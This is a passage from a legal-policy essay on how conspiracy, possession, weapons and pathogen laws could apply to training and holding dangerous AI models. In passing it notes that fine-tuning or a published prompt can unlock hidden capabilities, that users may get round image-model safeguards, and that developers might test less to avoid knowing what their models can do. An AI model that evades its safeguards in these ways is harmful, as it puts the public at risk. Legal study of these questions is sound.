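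Katyal admits that some of the psychology is tentative and that there is little research on criminal groups. Critics had made a similar complaint for decades. Abraham Goldstein wrote in 1959 that nobody had verified the supposed dangers of conspiracy, and noted that conspirators may leak information. Philip Johnson called for abolishing the crime of conspiracy in 1973. Others object to the power that a conspiracy charge gives prosecutors. Katyal treats leaks as an advantage, because every additional member is a potential witness and the threat of a conspiracy charge gives that person a reason to talk.

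Much of this could describe an AI company. Hundreds of specialists do work that none of them could do alone, and their loyalty to one another and to the project may make it harder to object. But Katyal expressly limits his argument to purely illegal enterprises, where the law aims to make the organisation less efficient. Few people want to make a company less efficient when its other products are useful. Lawmakers might still borrow the idea of rewarding people who speak up, since Asch's results suggest that one dissenter can make it easier for others to disagree.

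Conspiracy does not apply to the company as the law stands. The English statute covers an agreement only if carrying it out as intended would "necessarily" involve a crime, or would do so but for facts that make the crime impossible. The company's staff have agreed to train a general model, and they can do that as intended without committing any offence, even if a thief later uses the model to kill people.

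### Staff, investors and computing suppliers

The position would change if a legislature made training a crime. Ireland's Law Reform Commission explained in its consultation paper *Inchoate Offences* (2008) that inchoate offences attach automatically to new crimes. If Ireland made adultery a crime, for example, attempted adultery and conspiracy to commit adultery would become crimes too. An offence of training a model to a dangerous capability would likewise bring with it an offence of agreeing to train one. Engineers and executives could then be guilty after a planning meeting, before any training began, even if legislators had meant to draw the line at training.

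How many people could be charged with conspiracy would depend on how the training offence was worded. Conspirators in England generally have to intend or know the facts that make their plan criminal, and the Law Commission noted that this can make a conspiracy harder to prove than the crime itself. If the offence were training a model to a dangerous capability, staff who merely thought a general training run might produce one would probably not be conspirators, because nobody at the company knows in advance that it will. If the offence were training above a compute threshold without a licence, staff would know the relevant facts from the company's own plans, and conspiracy would be much easier to prove.

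A draft bill in the Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) would have widened the offence to cover people who deliberately take the risk that their plan will involve a crime. If dangerous training had also been an offence, staff who went ahead despite a known risk might then have been guilty. The bill balanced this with a defence for people who had acted reasonably. The commission argued that the further an act is from harm, the stronger the case for letting people's motives excuse them. The commission says its recommendations were accepted but will not become law.

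Without that defence, good motives do not help a conspirator. The Crown Prosecution Service cites Yip Chiu-Cheung v The Queen (1994), a drugs case in which the agreement was still a conspiracy even though one party was an undercover police officer who had joined only to catch the dealers. A safety researcher who joined an illegal training project to make it less dangerous could also count as a conspirator.

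Investors and computing suppliers are usually further from the decision to train. They may have agreed only to buy shares or to rent out chips by the hour. American law can treat someone who helps with a crime as guilty of it, but the US Supreme Court's *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949) requires that he take part in the venture "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A cloud company that rents chips to the man at its normal rate, knowing nothing of his plan, has no such wish. An investor in the general AI company wants it to produce a profitable model and presumably does not want an epidemic.

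English law covers more helpers. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person can be guilty of assisting an offence if he believes that someone will commit it, even if he does not want it committed and nobody ever commits it. A cloud company that believed the man would use its chips to prepare a murder could be guilty even if police arrested him the next day. The Act provides a defence for conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, which could protect a supplier that kept the man's account open at the request of the police.

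According to the Crown Prosecution Service, however, belief means more than suspicion, and a person who suspects something and shuts his eyes to it does not necessarily believe it, although a jury may take his doing so into account. A cloud company that noticed a strange fine-tuning job and chose not to ask about it might therefore escape liability. Lawmakers who want suppliers to check what their customers are training will have to impose that duty directly.

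## Possession offences and what it means to possess a model

Unlike attempt and conspiracy, a possession offence need not depend on what people plan to do, because the crime consists of having a particular thing. A possession offence for dangerous AI models could therefore apply to a company that intends no harm and has never used its model. The offence would continue for as long as the company kept the weights, as would the risk of theft.

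### Knowledge and control

In criminal law, a person possesses something if he controls it and knows that he has it, so a gun in a locked drawer at home counts. Criminal law normally punishes acts, but someone can possess a thing while asleep. Section 2.01(4) of the Model Penal Code deals with this by treating possession as an act if the person "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed" or was aware of his control for long enough "to have been able to terminate his possession". The Illinois General Assembly's *Possession as voluntary act* has much the same wording.

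The rule about time protects people who end up with something they did not choose to have. One New York defendant said he was only an overnight guest in a house that contained a weapon, and the state's highest court held that the jury should have been told about the rule (New York Appellate Digest, 2020). The rule gives less protection to an AI developer, who produced the weights on purpose.

The law is less clear on what a possessor must know about the object. According to the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, possession concerns only the physical object, and the definition of each offence determines whether the person must also know the object's particular qualities. Under the model jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a person must know what an item is to possess it. Suppose a woman knows there is a packet in her drawer but thinks the heroin in it is sugar.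 In Hawaii she possesses the packet, and whether her mistake excuses her depends on the offence, while under the New Jersey instructions she does not possess the heroin.

This difference matters for AI because a company always knows that it has the weights but may not know what the model can do.

### Forms of the offence

Legislatures have written possession offences in at least four forms, which differ in what a prosecutor must prove besides possession. The table applies each form to the two trainers from the discussion of attempt, the man who fine-tunes a model to design a pathogen and the company whose general model may also be able to design one.

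| Form | Ordinary example | The man | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain possession of a banned thing | A stun gun in Britain | Guilty if the law bans such models | Guilty if its model has the banned capability, unless ignorance is a defence |
| Possession with intent | Drugs held for sale | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Possession without lawful excuse | A kitchen knife carried in the street | Guilty | Depends on whether research or commerce is a good enough excuse |
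| Possession of tools for crime | A burglar's lock picks | Guilty | Not guilty |

Section 5.06 of the Model Penal Code makes it an offence to possess a tool of crime with intent to use it criminally. The tool must be specially made or adapted for crime, or be something that criminals commonly use and that the person has in suspicious circumstances. A locksmith can therefore own lock picks, and a company could own a model that is good at finding security flaws.

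A plain possession offence is the only kind that applies to the company regardless of why it has the model. Some laws on dangerous pathogens come close to this, and one American bill would ban possessing certain AI systems.

### Terrorist articles and information

The United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000 contains two possession offences that work differently. Section 57 makes it a crime to possess an article, even a harmless one, in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that the possession is for a purpose connected with terrorism. The accused has a defence if the purpose was innocent, and once he produces enough evidence to raise it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

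R v Zafar (2008) narrowed the offence. The defendants were young men who had extremist material on computers and discs. Prosecutors said they meant to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan. The Court of Appeal quashed their convictions because section 57 requires a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism. The accused must intend someone to use the article in committing, preparing or instigating such an act. Possessing it while also having terrorist plans is not enough.

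The man's model would probably meet this test if his cause were political, because he made it to design the weapon. A laptop full of speeches that had inspired him probably would not meet it.

Section 58 makes it an offence to possess a record containing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. In R v G (2009), a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia had collected material about explosives. He said he did it to provoke the prison staff. The House of Lords held that this was not a reasonable excuse, even if it was true. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew he had the record and knew what kind of information it contained, but not that he had a terrorist aim.

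The judges also limited the offence to information that is by its nature designed to give practical help to terrorists. Section 58 therefore does not cover everyday items such as street maps, and people do not have to justify owning one even though it could help a bomber.

Section 58 could therefore apply to the man even if he wanted to kill for money, a motive that puts him outside the offence of preparing terrorism. But a court would first have to decide whether weights "contain" information. A bomb manual has readable instructions, whereas a model file has billions of numbers that a computer can use to produce instructions on request. A court that cared about practical effect might treat the two alike. The company's model would probably still fall outside section 58, because it is useful to ordinary people for ordinary purposes.

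### Hacking tools

Software for breaking into computers raises the same difficulty more sharply, because network defenders and attackers use the same programs. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, calls on countries to criminalise making, selling or possessing a program designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime. The drafters chose that word as a compromise between covering only programs useful solely for crime, which would have been almost impossible to enforce, and covering every program with a criminal use, which would have included much of the security industry.

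The treaty adds that the possessor must intend someone to use the program for a crime, and it excludes authorised testing. Countries may also opt out of the possession offence.

Britain's version, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has no offence of simply possessing a hacking tool. Making one is a crime if the maker intends someone to use it for a computer offence, and obtaining one is a crime if the person intends to use it that way or pass it on for such use. To be guilty of supplying one, a person only has to believe that someone is likely to use it for such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years.

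A company that trains a model with Astra's hacking skills for defensive work lacks the intent that the making offence requires. If the company then sold access believing a customer was likely to use the model for break-ins, it might be guilty of supplying. British law on hacking tools already treats making a tool more leniently than supplying it, even when the tool is equally dangerous.

### The British offence on AI image generators

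In 2026 the United Kingdom created an offence that applies directly to possessing an AI model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in producing sexual abuse images of children, or in helping someone to produce them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the term covers both a file of weights and a website that runs the model.

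The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

Making, possessing and sharing AI-generated child sexual abuse images was already illegal, but according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the models used to make them were not. Offenders fine-tune an ordinary image model on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

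Under the new offence, someone who fine-tunes a model in this way is guilty even if he never generates a picture. A buyer who keeps the file but never opens it is also guilty, provided he knows or has reason to suspect what it is. Parliament has in effect accepted that possessing a model can be criminal whether or not anyone uses it.

The words "made or adapted for use" limit the offence. Many general image models could produce illegal pictures if a user got round their safeguards, but nobody made them for that purpose. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Capability alone is therefore not enough, so the company with the general model would not be guilty under a similar law about pathogens.

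A person accused of possession has a defence if they prove that they received the model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The time limit is much like the Model Penal Code's rule about time. They also have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was. The Act has further defences for crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

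Testing needed special treatment because a tester may have to produce abuse images to find out whether a model can, and producing them is itself a crime. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

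The government responded with a power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Parliament must approve a draft of any such regulations, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to test models before release.

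A possession offence for other dangerous capabilities would need a similar exemption. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to learn what criminals might do with the weights once it published them. Without an exemption, a ban on making or holding such a model could have criminalized that safety test.

In March 2026, Lord Hanson was still proposing what he called "minor drafting changes" to make the offence clear and consistent across the United Kingdom (Hansard, 2026). In late August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as not yet in force. Under section 255, ministers choose the starting date for England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own. No case law yet shows how courts will read the words "for use".

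Parliament chose differently for tools that make fake intimate pictures of people. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, makes it an offence to make or supply such tools, but not to possess them. The maximum sentence is three years. The court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made the tool for that use. A defendant who took all reasonable steps to stop people from making pictures without the subject's consent has a defence. This defence suits companies with general models better than anything in section 72, because it depends on their precautions.

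### Objections to possession offences

Legal scholars have criticised possession offences for decades, mostly with drugs and guns in mind. Markus Dubber, in *Policing Possession* (2001), argues that in the United States they have replaced the old vagrancy laws. Those laws let the police remove people they thought dangerous without waiting for a crime, until courts struck many of them down. Possession offences serve the same purpose because they are easy to detect and prove. If an officer searches a car and finds a gun, prosecutors need no victim and hardly any witnesses. Some statutes presume that everyone in the car possessed the gun.

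Dubber also thinks the Model Penal Code evades the real problem by declaring possession an act. Possession is a relationship between a person and an object. Punishing it means punishing people for being a source of danger, at a stage even earlier than attempt.

One reply is that keeping a thing can be a choice. Someone who learns that there is a gun in his cupboard and leaves it there for a month has chosen to keep it, and the rule about time is meant to ensure that he had the chance to get rid of it. This answers Dubber's point about acts reasonably well, but it doesn't address police power.

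Dubber's warning about police power applies much more to a possession ban aimed at individuals than to one aimed at companies. Only a few companies can train a leading model from scratch, and an inspector who visits them is unlikely to be looking for a pretext to arrest the staff. But fine-tuned models fit on a home computer. To find one, the police would have to search somebody's private files, and would see everything else on the machine.

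Andrew Ashworth, in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011), focuses on offences that ban possessing something because it might lead to harm later. Ashworth argues that convicting a possessor because he might commit a crime punishes him for a choice he has not yet made, and that convicting him because someone else might commit one requires a reason to hold him responsible for that person. He also objects to convicting people who did not know what they had, especially when the sentence is long.

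Supporters of these offences can reply that some objects do such damage, and have so few innocent uses, that the state may fairly ask everyone to do without them. The state can justify a ban on possessing nerve agents, for example, without predicting whether a particular owner will use one. This reply is strong for a model that someone has fine-tuned only to design pathogens, but weak for a general model that also helps with medical research, because people would lose a lot by doing without it.

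Ashworth's point about other people's crimes applies directly to theft of weights, where the harm depends on a thief. A legislature could argue that a company that stores its weights carelessly is itself at fault, just as a gun owner is at fault for leaving a loaded rifle on the porch. That argument justifies punishing careless storage, but a ban on possession would apply equally to companies that guard their weights well.

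### Who possesses the weights

Courts would have to apply these rules to a file that people can easily copy. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), guidance on new offences about pornographic images, treats possession as custody or control, which can include files in a cloud account. On the same approach, someone who stores weights on a rented server possesses them, even if the server is in another country.

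A customer who uses a model through a website probably does not possess it. She can send questions and read the answers, but she cannot copy, move or delete the weights. The developer can, so the developer possesses the model. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service is a harder case, because she has adapted the model without ever holding the result. The British image offence could still apply to her, because it punishes adapting a model separately from possessing one.

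The company that owns the servers may also have control over the weights. Under the British Act, an internet service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out. A hosting site such as Hugging Face would need a similar rule to operate safely under any ban.

Copying also increases the number of people a possession ban would reach. Someone who hands over a gun no longer has it, but a developer that sends weights to a contractor keeps its own copy, so both possess the model. Once a developer publishes its weights, thousands of strangers may possess the same model, and the ban would apply to all of them.

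### Hidden capabilities

A model is harder to classify than a gun because it may seem harmless until someone fine-tunes it or finds the right prompt. A court therefore needs to know which version of the model to judge.

Some models gain a dangerous capability only after fine-tuning, which changes their weights. If a court considered only the weights as they are, possessing the original model would be lawful and possessing the altered one would not. Someone could then lawfully keep a model that might take only an afternoon to make dangerous. If the court instead considered what the model could become, anyone who had downloaded a general model might be guilty because of what a skilled person could do to it.

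Britain's Firearms Act 1982 treats some imitation guns as real ones if a person can convert them without special skill and with ordinary household tools. A similar rule for AI would have to specify how much computation, data and expertise someone could need to convert a model into a dangerous one before the conversion no longer counted as easy. The amounts needed fall as methods improve, so a lawful model file could become unlawful without any change to it.

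Skilled prompting is different because it leaves the weights unchanged and only reveals a dangerous capability the model already had. If someone publishes the necessary prompt, every copy of the model had the capability before publication, without its owner knowing.

Whether those owners are guilty depends on the mental element. In Atkins v DPP (2000), an English court held that a man did not possess images that his computer had saved automatically without his knowledge. That decision would not help the owner of a model, who knows the file is there. In R v Deyemi (2007), the Court of Appeal held that two men who said they had mistaken a stun gun for a torch had no defence to possessing a prohibited weapon. If a legislature copied that rule for AI, a company could be guilty from the moment a training run produced the capability, weeks before any test revealed it.

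Few people would think this fair, and the British image offence avoids it by excusing people who had no cause to suspect what they possessed. But a leading developer would find even that defence hard to use. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and a developer that does this could hardly claim it had no cause to suspect one.

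A rule that required actual knowledge would be more lenient on developers, but the offence would begin only when a test revealed the capability, which the model might have had for months. A developer could delay that moment by testing less. A possession offence therefore cannot fairly apply from the moment a model acquires the capability unless legislators also create a separate duty to test.

### Deletion as a way of giving up a model

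The Model Penal Code's rule about time assumes that a person can get rid of the thing they possess. The obvious way to get rid of a file is to delete it. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on newly banned pornographic images says that possession is a continuing act, so people who already had the images had to delete them permanently or otherwise get rid of them before the offences took effect on November 6, 2026. The ministry published the guidance three weeks before that date.

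Deleting a file does not always end possession of it. In R v Porter (2006), police found deleted images on a man's computers. The Court of Appeal held that he no longer possessed any images he could not retrieve, and whether he could retrieve them depended partly on his skill and software. A developer with expert staff and several backups would therefore have to do more than delete a model's files from one folder to stop possessing it. Developers also save many versions of a model during training, and an earlier version may have the same capability as the last.

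Unlike someone who hands in a gun, a developer that sends a copy of its model to the police still has the weights, so it must delete its own copies too. Even then, it cannot delete copies that thieves or downloaders have taken, and it may still have the data and code to train the same model again. Deletion is a fair equivalent of surrender for judging the developer's guilt, but it makes the public safer only if no other copies exist and the developer does not train the model again.

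Deletion can also be wasteful, because the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and investigators may need them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved its research model's weights into restricted storage, where it could still study them. An absolute ban on possession would have made this a crime. A law could instead make it a crime to keep such weights unless the developer stores them securely and tells an authority.

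## Laws against making weapons and dangerous pathogens

American law already regulates possessing dangerous pathogens separately from using them. Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria if it registers with the government, but anyone who knowingly keeps them without registering faces up to five years in prison, whatever they meant to do with the bacteria.

Weapons law is a natural precedent for regulating training separately from deployment because it forbids making a weapon separately from using it. These laws have defined what is forbidden in at least five ways: by its purpose, by whether a peaceful use could explain its type and amount, by an official list, by a flat ban on private possession, and by the expected result of an experiment. All five are harder to apply to AI than to most weapons because a general model has mostly lawful uses, may gain a dangerous capability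 by accident during training, and can be copied at almost no cost.

### Purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits governments never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar rule, the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore lawfully keep chlorine that would be illegal if it were meant for artillery shells. The ban also covers a new nerve agent as soon as someone makes it, with no need to amend a list.

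Both treaties bind governments, which must pass their own criminal laws to bind individuals. In the United States, developing or possessing a biological agent "for use as a weapon" carries a sentence of up to life in prison.

A purpose test is weak because people can lie about their purpose. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through an organisation that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty has no inspectors who could have checked what the site was doing.

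A purpose test can also cover people its drafters never had in mind. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the door handle of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the chemical treaty, and she received six years in prison. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the statute did not cover a local assault like hers.

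A purpose test for training would cover the man with the pathogen model but not the company with the general one, as would the offences that require intent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates its definition of a weapon from its rules on inspecting ordinary industry. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A government must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year, even if nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing. An AI law could likewise define a crime by its purpose and base a reporting duty on something measurable, such as compute.

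### Types and quantities without a peaceful explanation

In 2001 Congress added an offence that does not require proof of a weapons purpose. Section 175(b) of Title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that is "not reasonably justified", under the circumstances, by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. The offence excludes agents in their natural environment, such as anthrax spores in a farmer's soil. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this prohibition as broader than the one on possession for use as a weapon.

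But the possessor may learn only afterwards whether his reasons for having the material were good enough. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist who used bacteria in exhibitions, called an ambulance for his wife, who had died in her sleep. Police noticed laboratory equipment in the house, and federal agents began a bioterrorism investigation. The bacteria were common laboratory species that rarely harm anyone. A grand jury charged Kurtz only with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge threw out the case in 2008.

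The quantity part of this test is useless for AI, because someone with one copy of a model can make a thousand the same day. The type of model still matters, but a general model's lawful uses would justify a company's possession of it even if the company stored the weights carelessly.

### Lists and registration

Regulating a list of specific agents avoids arguments about whether possession is justified. The US government lists several dozen pathogens and toxins as "select agents". Laboratories that keep them must register, follow security rules, have their staff vetted and report any theft or loss. Possessing a select agent without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, as is transferring one to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered. People in certain categories, such as those convicted of a serious crime, may not possess most select agents at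 all and face up to ten years in prison if they do.

The system began after Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud for misrepresenting himself to the supplier.

A law that relies on a list has to be exact. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because the statute cited the wrong sections of the regulations. Ricin was a select agent, but it was listed in a different section. Congress rewrote the reference in 2019. Lists also lag behind events. The virus that causes SARS spread around the world in 2003, but the government did not add it to the select agent list until 2012.

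Nine years is a long time in virology and would be far too long in AI, where developers replace their leading models within months. A list of named models would soon be out of date, and it would be unclear whether the list still covered a model after further fine-tuning. Officials could list capabilities instead, but then someone would have to test models for them, and the list would lose the certainty that made it attractive.

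The rules for hospitals are more useful because they address unplanned acquisition. A hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the find and destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory, generally within seven days of identifying the agent. A developer's duties could likewise begin when it discovers a dangerous capability in a finished model, with a similar period to secure the weights and notify an authority.

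### Flat bans

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code forbids any person to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire or possess one. The exception is for the government. Under section 2121, the President may authorise the Defense Department to make or acquire such weapons. The minimum sentence for violating section 2122 is 25 years, and the same penalty applies to attempt and conspiracy.

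A person can participate in developing a nuclear weapon long before anyone has one. In 2010 prosecutors charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, with conspiring to help develop a nuclear weapon for Venezuela. He had been dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Mascheroni later pleaded guilty to other charges, mainly involving secret nuclear data, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

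Congress wrote a similar ban for smallpox. Only people acting under the authority of the health secretary may produce or possess the virus, and anyone else who does so faces at least 25 years in prison. The ban extends to derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. Like a compute threshold, that percentage is easy to state, but it measures resemblance rather than danger, so the ban could cover a harmless derivative that shares 90% of the sequence.

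Flat bans are tolerable because private citizens have no good use for a bomb or for smallpox. Even so, the ban on atomic weapons depends on purpose, because the U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A general AI model has no such principal purpose, so a ban in this form would not cover it. If legislators dropped the words about purpose and banned any model with the dangerous capability, they would also ban such a model when a hospital uses it for medical research.

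### The ability to make a weapon

Nuclear law can forbid a country from acquiring a weapon while allowing it to acquire the means to make one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. A country may therefore enrich uranium for power stations. The fissile form usually makes up about 3% to 5% of the uranium in reactor fuel and about 90% in a bomb, but the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level.

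American law makes a similar distinction. It bans private atomic weapons outright, but section 2131 allows people to own facilities that produce nuclear material with a licence.

The treaty deals with the gap through inspections, which are supposed to reveal a diversion of material in time for other countries to respond. North Korea shows how this can fail. It joined the treaty in 1985, built up its ability to produce plutonium, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

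A general model is more like a uranium centrifuge than a bomb, which suggests requiring a licence or inspections instead of banning it. But an AI model can be misused sooner after someone obtains it. A country with centrifuges that decides to build a bomb must still enrich the uranium and construct the device, and inspectors may notice. Someone who steals a model capable of autonomous cyberattacks can use it as soon as they have computers to run it on, though a biological attack would still require laboratory work. Inspectors who arrive after the model has acquired the capability may be too late to prevent a theft, so security rules have to start earlier than they would for a uranium plant.

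### Expected results of an experiment

Rules on gain-of-function research most resemble a rule triggered by training an AI model, because they address dangers that the research itself may create. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability.

The White House's May 2025 executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" biological research. It defined this as work that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

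The 2025 wording covered accidental results only after they had happened. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. The scientists had not sought this result, so under the 2025 wording their experiment would have become dangerous research only once the virus existed.

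The order's replacement policy was due within 120 days but took more than fourteen months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, covers work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. The added "substantial risk" wording means the definition can cover work before it accidentally produces one of these outcomes, provided that someone could have foreseen the accident.

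An AI statute could use the same three verbs. The man with the pathogen model seeks a dangerous capability, and OpenAI achieved one with Astra. A company that trains a general model somewhat larger than its last may run a substantial risk of achieving one, even if it hopes not to.

The policy also requires the lead scientist to state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets the definition. If the project only might produce one of the outcomes, an independent body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and the scientists must plan the experiment so that the outcome does not occur. If ongoing work later appears to meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

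A similar penalty in AI law would discourage developers from testing less in order to avoid knowing what their models can do.

The policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. Reviewers are supposed to weigh the benefits of such work against its possible harm.

This method might work less well for AI, where outcomes may be harder to predict. Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A virologist who inserts one gene can reason about what that gene does, whereas pretraining makes a model better at almost everything, and no single step teaches it about pathogens. Still, a developer whose last model narrowly missed a dangerous threshold could not call it highly unlikely that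 a larger successor will cross it.

The test might therefore work for the leading developers, but it would cover nearly every large training run they start. In biology, the government refuses to fund work with a substantial risk of a listed outcome. An equivalent ban for AI would stop most development of leading models, and so block their lawful uses too. The definition could work in AI law only if it triggered lighter requirements, such as review, containment and security.

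The biological definition also depends on comparing a modified virus with the original, for instance to judge whether it has become more transmissible. AI developers intend every new model to be better than the last, so "enhancement" would cover all of them. A statute would need a fixed standard, such as whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, or whether it gives attackers much more help than the tools they can already get.

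Vague rules have caused problems even in biology. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. In 2025 the government had suspended 40 projects under the executive order, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

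Some of the trouble comes from poor execution. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, found similarly inconsistent wording on which institutions must set up review committees. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed the suspended research as waiting for guidance from the National Institutes of Health. An AI developer in the same position would have expensive chips sitting idle, while its competitors abroad would not have to wait.

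The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building AI models and using them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. The rules apply once someone plans to make the agent. This threshold is reasonable for biology as long as the people who use the design need a laboratory that follows the rules. It offers no protection against a thief who ignores the rules, and it would not work for cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

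The policy's sanctions also could not simply carry over to AI training. The main one is the loss of federal research money, and by the policy's own account, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous work they fund from other sources, but a laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Most leading AI developers are private companies that do not depend on research grants, so a training rule would need a statute backed by fines or orders.

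The last difficulty is that a developer that stops a training run still has the saved weights, which can be copied. Virologists who stop an experiment can lock up or destroy a few vials, but a duty to halt and report training runs would need rules on what happens to the weights. The select agent system already has suitable rules: registration, vetted staff, prompt reports of theft and no transfers to anyone unregistered. The experiment-based test could then determine which training runs fall under those rules, including runs whose developers never wanted a dangerous capability. The law would still need a separate offence based on purpose to cover the man with the pathogen model, since he is unlikely to register.

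## What the developer intended, foresaw or should have known

Most AI companies do not want their models to have dangerous capabilities, so a law meant to cover those companies has to require a lower level of fault than purpose.

### Levels of fault

American lawyers usually start from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which recognises four levels of culpability. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code ranks them by blame and recommends that legislatures use them instead of vague words such as "maliciously".

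Suppose a driver hits a cyclist. He acts with purpose if he wanted to hit her, and with knowledge if he was practically certain he would. He is reckless if he was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason, for instance by overtaking on a blind bend. He is negligent if he never noticed the risk and his failure to notice fell far below reasonable care. Under strict liability, the prosecutor need only prove that he hit her. The Code largely confines strict liability to minor violations that carry a fine.

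A statute that made it an offence to train a model to a dangerous capability could require different levels of fault, or none. If it required purpose, the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer wanted the capability, perhaps by showing that staff chose data to teach it. Knowledge would require proof that the developer was practically certain the run would produce the capability, which is hard to show before anyone has tested a partly trained version. For recklessness, forecasts or emails could show that staff saw a serious risk and went ahead without good reason. Negligence would depend on what a careful developer would have foreseen, and a court would have only a few companies to compare. Under strict liability, the prosecutor would need only a reliable test of the model. The same options exist for regulatory fines, but a regulator usually does not have to prove its case beyond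 reasonable doubt.

Awareness may be easier to prove for AI companies than for most defendants, because AI companies publish their worries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated one day earlier had concluded that the company's newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." This record would give a prosecutor very strong evidence of foresight. But if prosecutors can use candid forecasts as evidence, company lawyers will advise staff to stop writing them.

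### Endangerment offences

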